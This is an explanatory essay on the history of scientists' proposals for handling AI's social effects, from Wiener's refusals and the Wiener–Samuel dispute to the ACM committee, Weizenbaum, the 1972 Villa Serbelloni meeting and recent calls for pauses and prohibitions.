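# Public dialogue or moratorium: what scientists have proposed for AI's effects on society

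## What scientists asked for and when

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the part of computing that tries to make machines do things that take intelligence when people do them. Since the first electronic computers, some of the scientists closest to the work have voiced worries about its effects on jobs, war, privacy and political life. Many proposed more research. Others wanted someone to inform the public or ask its opinion. A smaller number wanted particular work to stop, whether for six months, until a law was in place, or for good.

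"Scientists" here means AI researchers and computer scientists, along with their professional associations and academies, such as the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the British Computer Society and the Royal Society. The group is not strictly defined. Accounts usually begin with Norbert Wiener, who was a mathematician, and some signatories of the latest statements run companies.

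Many of these proposals came before AI had wide public attention. A convenient dividing line is 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT and, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, set off the current AI boom. The press had covered the subject long before, though on a smaller scale. *Researchers in 1964 were already warning about the risks of AI* (Kahn, 2024) describes an October 1964 article in the business magazine *Fortune*, in which Gilbert Burck found fears of mass unemployment, and even of the end of civilisation, surrounding the scientists in the field. In 2015 Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others issued a letter recommending research to make AI "robust and beneficial", which more than eight thousand people had signed by 2021 (The New York Review of Books, 2021). The difference after 2022 was that very many people had used such a system themselves.

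### The remedies on one scale

The remedies differ in how much work stops and for how many people, ranging from a single scientist stepping back to a whole field giving up a line of inquiry.

Individual refusal means that a scientist declines to do or share certain work but leaves everyone else free to carry on. In *A Scientist Rebels*, Wiener (1947) refused to send a wartime paper to a researcher developing guided missiles, while conceding that the man could get it elsewhere.

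In an expert study, specialists examine a technology's likely effects and report on them, usually with advice about what to research next, while work on the technology continues. The longest-running study is meant to last a century. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traced its roots to a one-year panel of AI researchers that the AAAI convened in 2008–09, when Horvitz was its president.

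The middle of the scale concerns the public. "Public engagement" covers three rather different activities. *A Typology of Public Engagement Mechanisms* (Rowe and Frewer, 2005), which is widely used, distinguishes them by the direction in which information flows between the public and the sponsor, whoever commissions the exercise.

In public communication, information flows only from experts to the public. Horvitz and Selman (2009) report in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that one group on the panel suggested this kind of outreach to explain how unlikely it was that AI research would lead to radical outcomes, such as machines escaping human control.

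In a public consultation, information goes only from the public to the sponsor, who uses a survey or a call for comments to collect the opinions people already hold. In 2025, for example, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, polled Americans about superintelligence, which is AI that would greatly outperform humans at essentially all mental tasks. Hardin (2026) reported in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* that 64% thought nobody should develop it until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

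In a public dialogue, members of the public learn from specialists, discuss what they have heard, and report views meant to inform a decision. Rowe and Frewer call this "participation". They distinguish it from consultation because discussion changes the opinions of the participants, including the sponsors, so the result differs from a tally of first reactions. A well-known form is the citizens' jury, in which a small group chosen to reflect the population hears evidence over several days and then gives recommendations. In Britain, the Royal Society commissioned a dialogue on machine learning, the technique of training programs on data, and published the findings in 2017.

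This classification captures only the direction of flow, not how well an exercise is run or whether it affects decisions. A sponsor can ignore the result of an excellent dialogue, and legislators can be frightened into acting by a crude poll.

A moratorium temporarily halts some research, development or use until a set date or until a condition is met. For example, the ACM U.S. Technology Policy Committee's *Statement on Principles and Prerequisites for the Development, Evaluation and Use* (2020) urged governments and companies to suspend facial recognition, wherever they could foresee harm to people's rights, until comprehensive law governed it. A pause is a moratorium with a short stated length, such as the six months that the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for.

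A ban is a halt with no provision for ending it. In a July 2015 letter, AI and robotics researchers asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The Future of Life Institute (2015), which hosted the letter, later counted 20,171 signatures, including 2,981 from researchers in those two fields.

Relinquishment goes further than a ban because people give up the knowledge as well as the product. The term comes from Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, who applied it to robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. His article was on the cover of *Wired* in April 2000, according to Common Dreams' *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us--Revisited* (2015). A press report on the website of IATP, a farm-policy institute, quotes the core of the definition: "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".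 Joy's precedent was the US government's decision to stop developing biological weapons.

Pacing, a term from 2026, means deliberately controlling how fast frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) advances. It is hard to place on the scale from public dialogue to moratorium because it may or may not involve slowing these models now. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by AI company employees, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described these as tools for slowing development if that ever becomes necessary, so a person could sign without wanting a slowdown yet.

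People also don't keep to these definitions when they argue. In October 2025 the signatories of a statement on superintelligence demanded a "prohibition" that could be lifted once there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in, which makes it a moratorium with two conditions. Hardin reported that one signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, told the press it was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". A campaign's conditions for restarting, if it sets any, are a better guide to what it wants than the word it chooses.

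### An invented case

Suppose a laboratory has built a face-matching system that can identify almost any face on a street camera. A city's police force wants to buy it. Early tests suggest that it makes more mistakes with some ethnic groups than with others.

| Remedy | What happens to the face-matching system |
|---|---|
| Individual refusal | One engineer resigns and keeps an unpublished method private; the rest of the team finishes the system |
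| Expert study | A professional body appoints a panel to measure the error rates; the police buy the system while the panel is still meeting |
| Public communication | The developers hold open evenings to explain how matching works; nobody records the replies |
| Public consultation | The police survey two thousand residents and publish the percentages for and against |
| Public dialogue | Forty residents spend three weekends questioning developers, officers and civil-liberties lawyers, then write recommendations that the police have promised to answer |
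| Moratorium | The city forbids police use until the legislature has set a standard for accuracy; laboratory work continues |
| Ban | The city forbids police use and names no date or condition for its return |
| Relinquishment | Researchers everywhere stop working on identifying faces at a distance and publish nothing more about it |

The effect of a moratorium or a dialogue depends largely on its details. If the legislature never sets its standard, the moratorium becomes a ban that nobody voted for. If the police install the cameras during the second weekend of the dialogue, the forty residents are advising on a purchase that has already happened. A halt on use still lets the laboratory improve the matcher, so the system that returns after a moratorium may be much more accurate, or simply much more powerful, than the one people objected to.

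In June 2020, amid protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM told Congress it would no longer offer facial recognition software. Two days later, Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its own product (New America, *Companies Are Halting Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, 2020). By the end of the month, the ACM's U.S. policy committee had called for facial recognition to be suspended until there was a law governing it, and Boston's mayor had signed a ban (Biometric Update, *ACM’s U.S. Policy Committee pushes for facial recognition suspension*).

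### Who decides, and what happens meanwhile

Proposals differ on who should decide about a technology and whether work on it should continue while they decide. An expert study leaves the judgment to specialists and lets the work continue. Molecular biologists in the 1970s also kept the judgment mostly among specialists, but they halted some experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different organisms) until they had met to discuss the risks. A public dialogue includes other people's views, and work normally continues during it. The superintelligence statement of 2025 is unusual because it makes restarting work depend on both scientists and the public.

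The case for letting specialists decide is that they understand the technology. The AAAI panel thought that the general public, along with novelists and futurists, dwelt on utopia and catastrophe and overlooked nearer problems. An objection is that many of the choices are not technical. An engineer can measure how often a face matcher errs, but no measurement settles how many wrongful arrests a city should tolerate. The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" said that such decisions should not fall to "unelected tech leaders". Yet it called for AI laboratories and independent experts to draw up safety rules during a six-month pause, and it is not obvious when in those six months the public would have had a say.

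Joy and the inventor Ray Kurzweil disagreed about whether work should continue, and their positions have changed little since. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) answered Joy that the technologies were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines with responsible oversight. If that is right, a scientist who stops hands the work to somebody else. Joy's side could reply that "inevitable" assumes nobody can coordinate, and that governments did coordinate over biological weapons. The disagreement is therefore partly about the factual question of whether enough of the people able to do the work would stop at the same time. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* took a position between the two. They accepted that no company or country would readily slow down alone, and concluded that someone should build the means of slowing down together.

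### Timeline, 1947 to 2026

- January 1947: Wiener refuses in print to share his research with a missile builder.
- 1948: Wiener, in the book *Cybernetics*, wants a large public to understand where automatic machines are heading.
- 1961: Mortimer Taube, a specialist in information retrieval, attacks the idea of thinking machines in *Computers and Common Sense*.
- October 1964: *Fortune* publishes Burck's article "Will the computer outwit man?"
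- 1972: AI researchers meet to consider what their field may do to society.
- 1975: molecular biologists discuss the risks of recombinant DNA at Asilomar in California, a meeting that AI researchers later take as a model.
- 1976: Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that people should not hand certain tasks to computers.
- April 2000: Joy proposes relinquishment.
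- February 2009: the AAAI panel meets at Asilomar and doubts the more radical fears.
- 2014: Horvitz sets out the One Hundred Year Study.
- 2015: Hawking and others ask for research on robust and beneficial AI, and in July AI researchers ask for a ban on autonomous weapons.
- 2017: the Royal Society publishes its public dialogue on machine learning.
- June 2020: the ACM committee calls for a suspension of facial recognition.
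- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- March 2023: researchers and others ask for a six-month pause in training the largest models.
- 22 October 2025: the Future of Life Institute releases the statement on superintelligence.
- 28 July 2026: employees of the leading AI companies publish *Pacing the Frontier*.
- October 2026: more than two dozen researchers propose a halt to training of perhaps ten years, enforced through chips that can run AI models but not train them, as Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* reports.
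- 30 November 2026: Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, asks that the US government have the power to halt advanced AI development temporarily.

### The older story of lone dissenters

This list has so few names from before 2000 that it fits a familiar account in which AI's critics were isolated dissenters. Insiders wrote most of the field's early histories, which describe AI as beginning at a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College and then facing only two notable opponents, the Berkeley philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle.

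Garvey, a scholar of science and technology studies, rejected that account in a 2021 survey of more than sixty years of AI criticism, which introduced a double issue of the journal *Interdisciplinary Science Reviews*. The survey's bibliography includes work by Wiener, by a US Senate committee in 1963 and by the economist Wassily Leontief in the 1980s. Some early critics belonged to the technical community, among them the mathematicians Richard Bellman and Stuart Dreyfus, Hubert's brother. Taube ran research divisions at the Library of Congress and had built a successful data-processing business. In his book he compared AI to astrology and proposed that science should have critics, as literature does. Alvin Weinberg, director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, took the proposal seriously in 1962, including Taube's point that the public was paying for the computers. In the same double issue,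 Zachary Loeb used Weizenbaum's letters to the historian Lewis Mumford to show that even Weizenbaum, whom former colleagues liked to portray as a loner, belonged to a wider circle of social critics.

The correction is convincing on numbers, but it is less clear that these people formed a single tradition. Taube thought AI research was close to a fraud, which is nearly the opposite of fearing that it would succeed. Someone who believes thinking machines are a myth has reason to cut funding for the research but little reason to ask for a moratorium on safety grounds. Garvey also wrote as an advocate for the critics, and a long bibliography cannot show how many working AI researchers agreed with them at the time.

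## The scientist's duty to warn

Several of AI's early critics had helped build the machines that worried them, and they thought this gave them a duty. They believed a scientist who foresaw a danger should at least warn the people it would harm, and some thought the scientist should also refuse to do the work. Norbert Wiener tried both. He was the mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

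### Wiener's letters

In January 1947, Wiener refused to share his wartime paper with a missile builder, breaking the custom that scientists gave information to anyone who seriously asked for it. In the published letter, he said that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had changed this. He argued that the atomic scientists had ended up giving unlimited power to the people they least trusted with it, and that spreading information about a weapon now made its use practically certain. He also thought that military secrecy was ruining science, so he knew that censoring himself might look arbitrary. His defence was that he would not accept a censorship in which he had no part.

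Wiener admitted that the protest was only "pro forma", since the paper was available elsewhere. He valued the chance to raise the issue, so that other scientists could make up their own minds before somebody wrote to them. Fenwick (1947), a sympathetic reader, called the refusal honourable but "of limited utility" in *Pure Science*, an article for the socialist weekly *Labor Action*, and conceded that critics with lower morals than Wiener's had the better logic.

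Wiener also misjudged guided missiles, writing that they could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would protect nobody at home. Within a decade, the United States was deploying them to shoot down bombers. Wiener had designed a prototype of an automatic anti-aircraft gun during the war, according to Technology and Society's *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies* (2017), so he was unusually well placed to expect this use.

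Automation was a harder case for Wiener because he saw good in it as well as harm. In *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, an extract from his book *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) compared a coming second industrial revolution with the first. No labourer could live on a wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel, and fast computers would do the same to people who made routine decisions for a living. He thought the ideas could not be suppressed, and that trying to do so would leave them to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers". He thought researchers could inform the public and limit their own work to fields remote from war and exploitation, such as physiology. He wrote of "a very slight hope" that the good would outweigh the harm.

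Wiener had already tried to warn the American unions. One or two senior people in the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a union federation, listened sympathetically but could not take the matter further. He attributed this to union officials' knowing about pay disputes and shop conditions but having no training in larger questions.

In August 1949 Wiener tried again, this time by writing to Walter Reuther, president of the United Auto Workers. A leading industrial corporation had asked him whether to go into automatic control devices, and he had refused to advise it. The letter, *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (1949), contains the technical advice he withheld from the company, which was to connect a small, cheap, fast computer to photoelectric cells and thermometers, let it turn shafts, and feed the position of the shafts back into it. This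 would lead to a car assembly line without employees. Wiener guessed that the resulting crisis would come in ten to twenty years, or in two if a war pulled workers into the armed services.

Wiener offered Reuther two courses and promised to back either. The union could enter the business before the corporations did and keep the profits for labour, or it could try to suppress the ideas completely. He wrote that his silence would achieve nothing because somebody else would soon urge such an obvious method on the manufacturers.

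Wiener correctly predicted where automation was heading but expected it too soon. Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer who had written a celebrated checkers (draughts) program, revisited the forecast in comments on an earlier paper of Wiener's. Samuel (1981) pointed out that Wiener, like most people in the early 1950s, had underestimated how hard it is to connect a computer to the physical world, and especially to make it see. The automatic factory had still not fully arrived. Computers had spread fastest in information handling, which Wiener had thought largely beyond them. Samuel nevertheless judged that Wiener's account of what the automatic factory would do to society was "still valid". A union that had acted on Wiener's letter would have prepared for a real problem, but decades early and perhaps for the wrong workers.

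### Machines faster than their critics

Wiener's most lasting argument was about speed. He presented it in a lecture to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in December 1959, and *Science* printed the lecture the following May. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) begins by describing a widespread belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people did not put into it, so people can always step in and change its course.

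He answered with game-playing programs. The simplest kind scores each possible move by adding up features of the resulting position, each multiplied by a weight that says how much it matters:

score = w₁ × (lead in pieces) + w₂ × (freedom to move) + w₃ × (command of the board)

The program plays the move with the highest score. Because the weights never change, an opponent can learn how it plays and beat it with the same trick twice. A learning program periodically searches the record of past games for the weights that best separate wins from losses, then plays on with those weights. Wiener reported that such programs could beat the person who wrote them at checkers after ten to twenty hours of practice, though they were still clumsy at finishing off a won game. The programmer had written the method of learning but could no longer tell the purpose of a given move without a long investigation.

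Wiener accepted that people could probably understand any machine's behaviour sooner or later. His point was that "later" may be no use. To prevent a disaster, somebody has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, and act:

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the harm is irreversible

An off switch lets an operator stop a machine faster, but it doesn't help the operator notice sooner that the machine needs stopping. Wiener compared the operator's position to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which the muscles work but the nerves no longer report where the limbs are, so the patient falls over.

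Speed is dangerous mainly when the goal is badly stated. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It fills warehouses with bottles nobody wants, and the owner goes bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener thought somebody would probably use learning machines to decide when to launch a nuclear war. Nobody could train them on real wars, so they would have to learn from war games, and a machine might choose a strategy that won on points but destroyed the nation. He wrote that people therefore had to be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

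People do use machines that act faster than they can. A fuse cuts the current before anyone could reach the switch. That works because an engineer can specify in advance how much current is too much. Wiener's argument is strongest where nobody has specified the harm in advance, as with the unsold bottles.

He also compared fifty years of science to a day in a person's life, and concluded that researchers see very little of the process they belong to. He agreed that knowing something is better than knowing nothing, but said this does not mean people should put new powers to use as fast as possible. He asked scientists to imagine as fully as they could where the work might lead, but he did not ask for a halt.

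### Samuel's refutation

Samuel answered in *Science* on 16 September 1960. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie", does not work by magic and has no will. Apart from rare malfunctions, he argued, only what somebody has put in comes out. He held that any intentions the machine seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from them by rules the programmer set. To think otherwise, he said, was to believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

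The claim that nothing comes out which has not gone in is true in the sense that every weight in a checkers program follows from its rules and the games it has played. It is false if it means that the programmer must know the result or be able to predict it. The best evidence for this is Samuel's own work. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) reported that a program could learn to beat its author in eight or ten hours, even less time than Wiener allowed. Samuel had given it the rules, a sense of direction, and an incomplete list of features, without saying how much each mattered or even whether it was good or bad. The gap between what programmers put in and what they can predict has since grown. Developers of today's large models choose the training method and the data, then run tests to find out what the model can do.

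His point about subsidiary intentions is correct, but it is closer to Wiener's position than to a refutation of it. The bottle factory has no purpose except the one its owner gave it, and the owner goes bankrupt because the machine carries out that purpose exactly.

Samuel was right that 1960s machines had no will, and Wiener had invited the objection. He had compared intelligent machines to clever Greek slaves who ended up directing their Roman masters, and had revived the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler's prediction that machines might come to dominate people. Readers could easily take this for a claim that machines would rebel. But Samuel's points about will and magic don't refute the argument from speed, because a system with no desires can still do damage faster than its operator can follow.

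Wiener and Samuel disagreed partly about emphasis. In a 1952 paper, which Samuel quoted with approval in 1981, Wiener said that the only dangers machines offered were those of "our own stupidities and shortcomings". In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, he located the danger in "intellectual laziness" about what to leave to machines. Samuel agreed that people were at fault and inferred that warnings about computers were misdirected. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and two decades later he still thought Wiener's followers did civilisation a disservice by blaming the computer for human failings.

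In 1981, however, Samuel conceded that one of Wiener's early reasons not to worry had weakened. Wiener had argued in 1952 that computers were crude compared with the brain, but new chips were closing that gap. Samuel thought the reassuring conclusion still held.

Newspapers in 1960 presented the dispute as one between a worried professor and a computer company. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a page from that year with a headline reporting that IBM experts saw no threat of electronic brains taking over. IBM sold computers, which is a reason to check Samuel's arguments. They are stronger about what machines are than about what their makers can foresee.

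### The ACM and "computer people"

While Wiener was addressing the public, the ACM considered what its own members owed to society. In June 1958, its Council authorised the president to appoint a committee of four on the "social responsibilities of computer people". Saul Gorn chaired it. Its best-known member was Edmund Berkeley, a mathematician and former insurance actuary who had helped to found the ACM. Berkeley edited the magazine *Computers and Automation*, which published the committee's report and later reprinted it.

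The reprint in Computers and Automation (1961) lists four things that people who work with computers cannot rightly do. They may not ignore the responsibilities of the job or hand them over to somebody else, so an employee who thinks an order immoral must "argue the point or resign or both". They may not fail to consider how their special skills could benefit or harm society; the committee's example of harm was helping to apply computers to the extermination of millions. Finally, they may not avoid choosing when duties conflict, as when advancing pure knowledge conflicts with serving humanity.

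The committee thought some uses were clearly desirable, including research on cancer and mental illness, city traffic control, and machine translation. As an example of a clearly undesirable use, it quoted William Pickering, head of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, who feared that a radar set, a telephone circuit and a computer would one day decide to destroy an enemy nation, and that an observer who asked for time to check the calculations would already be too late. Wiener made the same argument about speed in his lecture a year later. The committee added that many uses fit neither category.

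The members disagreed about how far a technical society should involve itself in such matters. Computers and Automation (1959) reported that the Council accepted the report in March 1959, defeated a motion to discharge the committee, and kept it on stand-by. Accepting the report did not commit the association to anything. The British computer pioneer Maurice Wilkes, who sat on the Council, had warned that articles on social responsibility might lead some foreign governments to treat the ACM's publications differently, for example when handling them in the post. By 1961 the committee had not produced a second report, but it had arranged two sessions of talks at annual meetings.

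Some members who did military work disagreed with the report's general direction. Berkeley presented their case in an editorial, writing that they were building defences that would make aggression look like a very bad idea to any rational enemy, so that the United States would never suffer what Hitler's armies had done to Europe. These members were also appealing to a duty to society. The committee had told people to resolve such conflicts for themselves, so it had no basis for saying that these members had resolved theirs wrongly.

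Berkeley became blunter. At the ACM's twenty-fifth anniversary dinner in August 1972, during the Vietnam War, he told the audience that anyone furthering the military use of computers should quit. *On the Procrustean Bed* (Longo, 2013) describes people streaming out of the room, led by Grace Hopper, the programming pioneer who had worked with Berkeley at Harvard during the Second World War. The toastmaster then proposed a toast to Berkeley as the ACM's founder, and the remaining guests joined in.

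### Weizenbaum and what computers ought not to do

Berkeley had also corresponded with Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated conversation. *Edmund Berkeley (1909-1988)* (Roach, 2024) describes papers from 1965 in which Weizenbaum apparently sent Berkeley an example of the strong feelings the program could arouse.

ELIZA searched a typed sentence for keywords, picked the one with the highest rank, and fitted part of the sentence into a ready-made reply, changing "my" to "your" as needed. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist who mostly turns the patient's words back into questions. If someone mentioned their mother, it might ask to hear more about the family, without understanding what a mother is. Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him write the program, still asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Some psychiatrists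 proposed developing such programs into treatments that could handle hundreds of patients an hour.

These reactions disturbed Weizenbaum more than anything the program did. In May 1972 he published "On the Impact of the Computer on Society" in *Science*. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, summarises his complaint that the typical essay on the subject ended by trusting the computer scientist to protect everyone from harm. Though he was an expert himself, Weizenbaum warned the public not to leave the matter to experts. He wanted people to look at the side effects of computing, above all on "man's image of himself", and to find human answers to human questions.

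In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that computers should not be given some tasks even if they can do them. Much of the debate until then had been about whether computers could do what people do. In his terms, computers decide by calculating from rules, while people choose, which draws on having lived a human life. On this view, even if a machine could one day hand down the same sentences as a good judge, it would be wrong to use it, because the defendant is owed judgment by someone who understands what prison is. The psychologist Richard Gregory had already considered a machine judge in 1971 and concluded that no measurement of results could settle the matter, because it was a moral one.

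Weizenbaum named two kinds of work that researchers should avoid or approach with the greatest caution. The first, which he called simply obscene, included connecting an animal's brain to a computer and replacing people with machines in jobs that call for respect, understanding or love, such as psychotherapy. The second was work with irreversible side effects that nobody can fully foresee. He made an exception for work that meets a pressing human need that nothing else can readily meet. His example of the second kind was automatic speech recognition, which he feared would make it easier for governments to listen in on telephone calls.

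The fiercest reply came from John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" and whose views on machine judges Weizenbaum had attacked in the book. In a review called "An Unreasonable Book", McCarthy argued that using a program as a therapist would be moral if it cured people. The proposal to stop "obscene" research alarmed him because the word was vague enough for officials or political movements to use against any research they disliked. Benjamin Kuipers, then a doctoral student at MIT, took the moral questions more seriously but thought the harsh accusations against AI researchers distracted from them.

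Donald Michie, who led machine intelligence research at Edinburgh, had already circulated the 1972 paper to a conference he organised that year. Powell cautions that this did not signal agreement, and many attendees became outspoken critics of Weizenbaum in 1976. Michie himself approached the subject by polling computer scientists about when intelligent machines would arrive and what would follow, questions that Weizenbaum did not think experts should settle.

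McCarthy's point about vagueness is strong. A funding agency or an ethics board cannot apply "obscene" as a standard, and even well-meaning insiders disagree about the cases. The ACM committee, for example, had listed computer research on mental illness among the plainly good uses. His test of whether people get better is less decisive. It works for medicine, where patients want above all to recover, but it assumes that only the result of therapy or a trial matters, which Weizenbaum denied. Speech recognition has since given some support to both men. People who cannot use a keyboard dictate to their computers, and intelligence agencies can search recorded calls for words.

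### The duty, premise by premise

Wiener, Berkeley and Weizenbaum never put the case for a duty to warn in one formal argument. Their reasons fit together roughly as follows:

1. The builders of a technology know things about it that the public does not.
2. They have helped to bring it about.
3. It may do serious harm to people who had no say in it.
4. They are in a position to make themselves heard.
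5. So they should warn the public, and should sometimes refuse to do the work.

The first premise is plainly true of the machine itself. In 1949 very few people could have described the control system in Wiener's letter. But knowing how to build a machine does not make someone an expert in its social effects. Wiener's knowledge of feedback loops was not enough to predict when factories would install them, how employers would respond, or whether new jobs would replace the old ones. William Olson, who directed the villa where Michie's conference met, said the computer specialists at the conference badly needed social anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers among them.

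One way to meet this objection is to narrow the duty. Scientists would report what the machine can do, how fast it acts and how it fails, and economists, lawyers and the people affected would work out the rest. Wiener came fairly close to this when he offered Reuther his technical and social ideas so that the union could judge them for itself. But a technical fact alone may alarm nobody. Wiener would probably not have got a union president's attention by saying that a computer can read a thermometer and turn a shaft if he had not also concluded that factories could run without workers.

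A scientist's duty to warn may not depend on having contributed to the work. A passer-by who sees that a bridge is down should stop the traffic, whoever built the bridge, and Lewis Mumford warned about computers though he had built none. Basing the duty on contribution invites the reply that the work would have happened anyway, a point Wiener made when he said the ideas were "very much in the air". The ACM committee also noted that in modern society each person performs only a small fraction of any piece of work, which makes it hard to say whose product the result is. Contribution matters more for refusal, since only someone who is part of the work can withdraw from it.

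Nobody in these disputes denied that the stakes were public, but a false alarm can also harm the public by frightening people away from a useful technology or leading them to ignore the next warning. Suppose that a false alarm does a tenth as much damage as the disaster, and that a warning would avert the disaster half the time. A warning is then worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is above about one in six. If a false alarm does almost no harm, a far smaller chance is enough to justify a warning. Much of the quarrel between Wiener and Samuel was about these quantities, which neither man could measure. The military programmers add another difficulty, because they believed that the public would be in greater danger if they stopped.

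Scientists need fame to be heard, but fame in mathematics does not make someone an expert on employment. Its effect also fades. Business audiences listened respectfully to Wiener, but by the time he addressed a management society's dinner in Manhattan, Time's *Come the Revolution* referred to his "standard warning". A junior programmer has no such audience and more to lose. Even Wiener suffered for his position. He refused money from the Defense Department, and *Technology and Society* describes how American cybernetics then became based in two military-funded laboratories while he looked on. Berkeley wrote in 1955 that the fear of guilt by association had made him speak less freely. These risks make it hard to impose a duty to warn on everyone with relevant knowledge.

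These objections leave a fairly modest duty to warn. Builders who have good evidence of a serious danger should make the technical facts public and state the limits of their knowledge. The case for refusing the work is strongest when the harm is the product's intended use, as with a weapon, and much weaker when it is one possible result among many.

### Why a refusal is not a moratorium

A moratorium covers everyone who might do the work, not just the scientists who refuse to do it. This matters when a single laboratory is enough to build something, because it may still get built even if each laboratory is very likely to decline. If ten laboratories could build it and each independently has a 90% chance of declining, the chance that all ten decline is about 35%. With twenty laboratories, it falls to about 12%.

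Refusals also change who does the work. If everyone who agreed with Berkeley in 1972 had quit, the military projects would have lost the people most likely to object from inside. Wiener also worried about leaving automation to the least scrupulous engineers. Relinquishment, as Bill Joy later proposed it, avoids this problem only if the whole field takes part.

Refusal can still delay a project when very few people have the skill to do the work, and it can draw attention, as Wiener's did. It becomes a moratorium only if the people able to do the work agree to stop, set a condition for starting again, and can each check that the others have stopped. Wiener asked his fellow scientists only for "independent decisions". The ACM was better placed to arrange such an agreement, since many of those people were its members, but its committee recommended discussion, and the Council accepted the report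 on non-binding terms.

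## The argument that it was too early to act

Many AI researchers have taken the risks of their work seriously without refusing to do it or asking anyone else to stop. They thought experts should study the dangers first, and that no one should make rules, halt any work or change what researchers build until the machines were more capable and better understood. Two groups of leading researchers came to roughly this conclusion, one in 1972 and the other in 2009.

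### Villa Serbelloni, 1972

The 1972 group met from 11 to 15 June at Villa Serbelloni, a Rockefeller Foundation conference centre on Lake Como. Donald Michie of Edinburgh, a former Bletchley Park codebreaker who then became a geneticist, organised the meeting and spent almost two years corresponding with the Foundation about it. In April 1971 he told the Foundation that he wanted to discuss "some very startling social repercussions". His examples of threats were lost jobs, military dangers, and damage to people's opinion of their own intellect.

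Powell, who reconstructed the meeting from the Foundation's archive and Michie's papers, found that Michie first called it "The Social Responsibility of the Machine Intelligence Worker", but that by June 1972 the title was "The Social Implications of Machine Intelligence Research". The new title allowed for good effects as well as bad, and it let the participants discuss what might happen to society without asking what any of them ought to do differently.

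Michie sent the Foundation a 1971 paper by his former Edinburgh colleague Richard Gregory to show what he had in mind. Gregory thought the history of engineering could teach people how unexpected harm arises. One of his examples was the horse-drawn bus, which led builders to put poor housing in valleys that were hard to drain, and the residents fell ill. Gregory had moved to Bristol by then and did not attend.

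Ten men took part. Michie, John McCarthy, Cordell Green, Peter Landin and John Alan Robinson were academics. Daniel Bobrow and Robert Taylor came from Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, Peter Will from IBM, and Takayasu Ito from Mitsubishi Electric. Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland whom Michie invited as a "lay assessor", was the only one without a background in machine intelligence. Michie insisted that his wife, the psychologist Jean Hayes Michie, was a genuine member of the conference, but the villa's director grouped her with the other wives, and Green left her out of his outline of the discussions.

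According to that outline, the group discussed these risks:

- people losing freedom as they hand decisions to machines;
- people losing control because they cannot understand complex systems;
- automatic systems running cities without regard for human values;
- tools for "political megalomaniacs";
- a tyranny of the majority, with better means of watching, persuading and coercing people;
- "cut-throat" international competition in machine intelligence.

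The proposed remedies were mostly more research, for example on programs that could understand other programs. The group also considered having the state monitor and control access to large databases to keep them from would-be dictators. It discussed people merging with intelligent machines to form "mixed societies", which Green recorded as possibly good or bad.

Michie gave the participants the same questionnaire on the first day and the last. He asked when machines would reach roughly adult human intelligence, on a scale from five to fifty years. He also asked whether human cultural life would then wither, improve or stay the same, and whether there was a significant risk of an eventual "take-over". He later put the questions to sixty-seven British and American computer scientists and published the results as a graph.

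At the end, the group signed a joint conclusion. The signatories acknowledged that computing and automation were having a wide range of increasingly important social consequences, but said that machine intelligence needed more time before it was "developed to any significant degree". They recommended no action and did not commit to further work.

### Did they mean it?

Powell calls the claim that it was too early "disingenuous", arguing that the group speculated freely while saying it was too soon to do so, and that its members had other reasons for delay.

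One of those reasons was money. The applied mathematician James Lighthill was reviewing British AI research for its government funders. In his report, submitted in 1972 and published the next year, he called for moving funding from "building robots" to biomedical and industrial applications, and was especially critical of Michie's work. Michie knew this criticism was coming when he set the final agenda. In February he wrote that Lighthill should either "be for us" or "get with it". The programme he had described to the Foundation in 1971 consisted entirely of threats, but Green's outline has about as many benefits as risks. The benefits include computer aids for artists and an "overwhelming" contribution to science.

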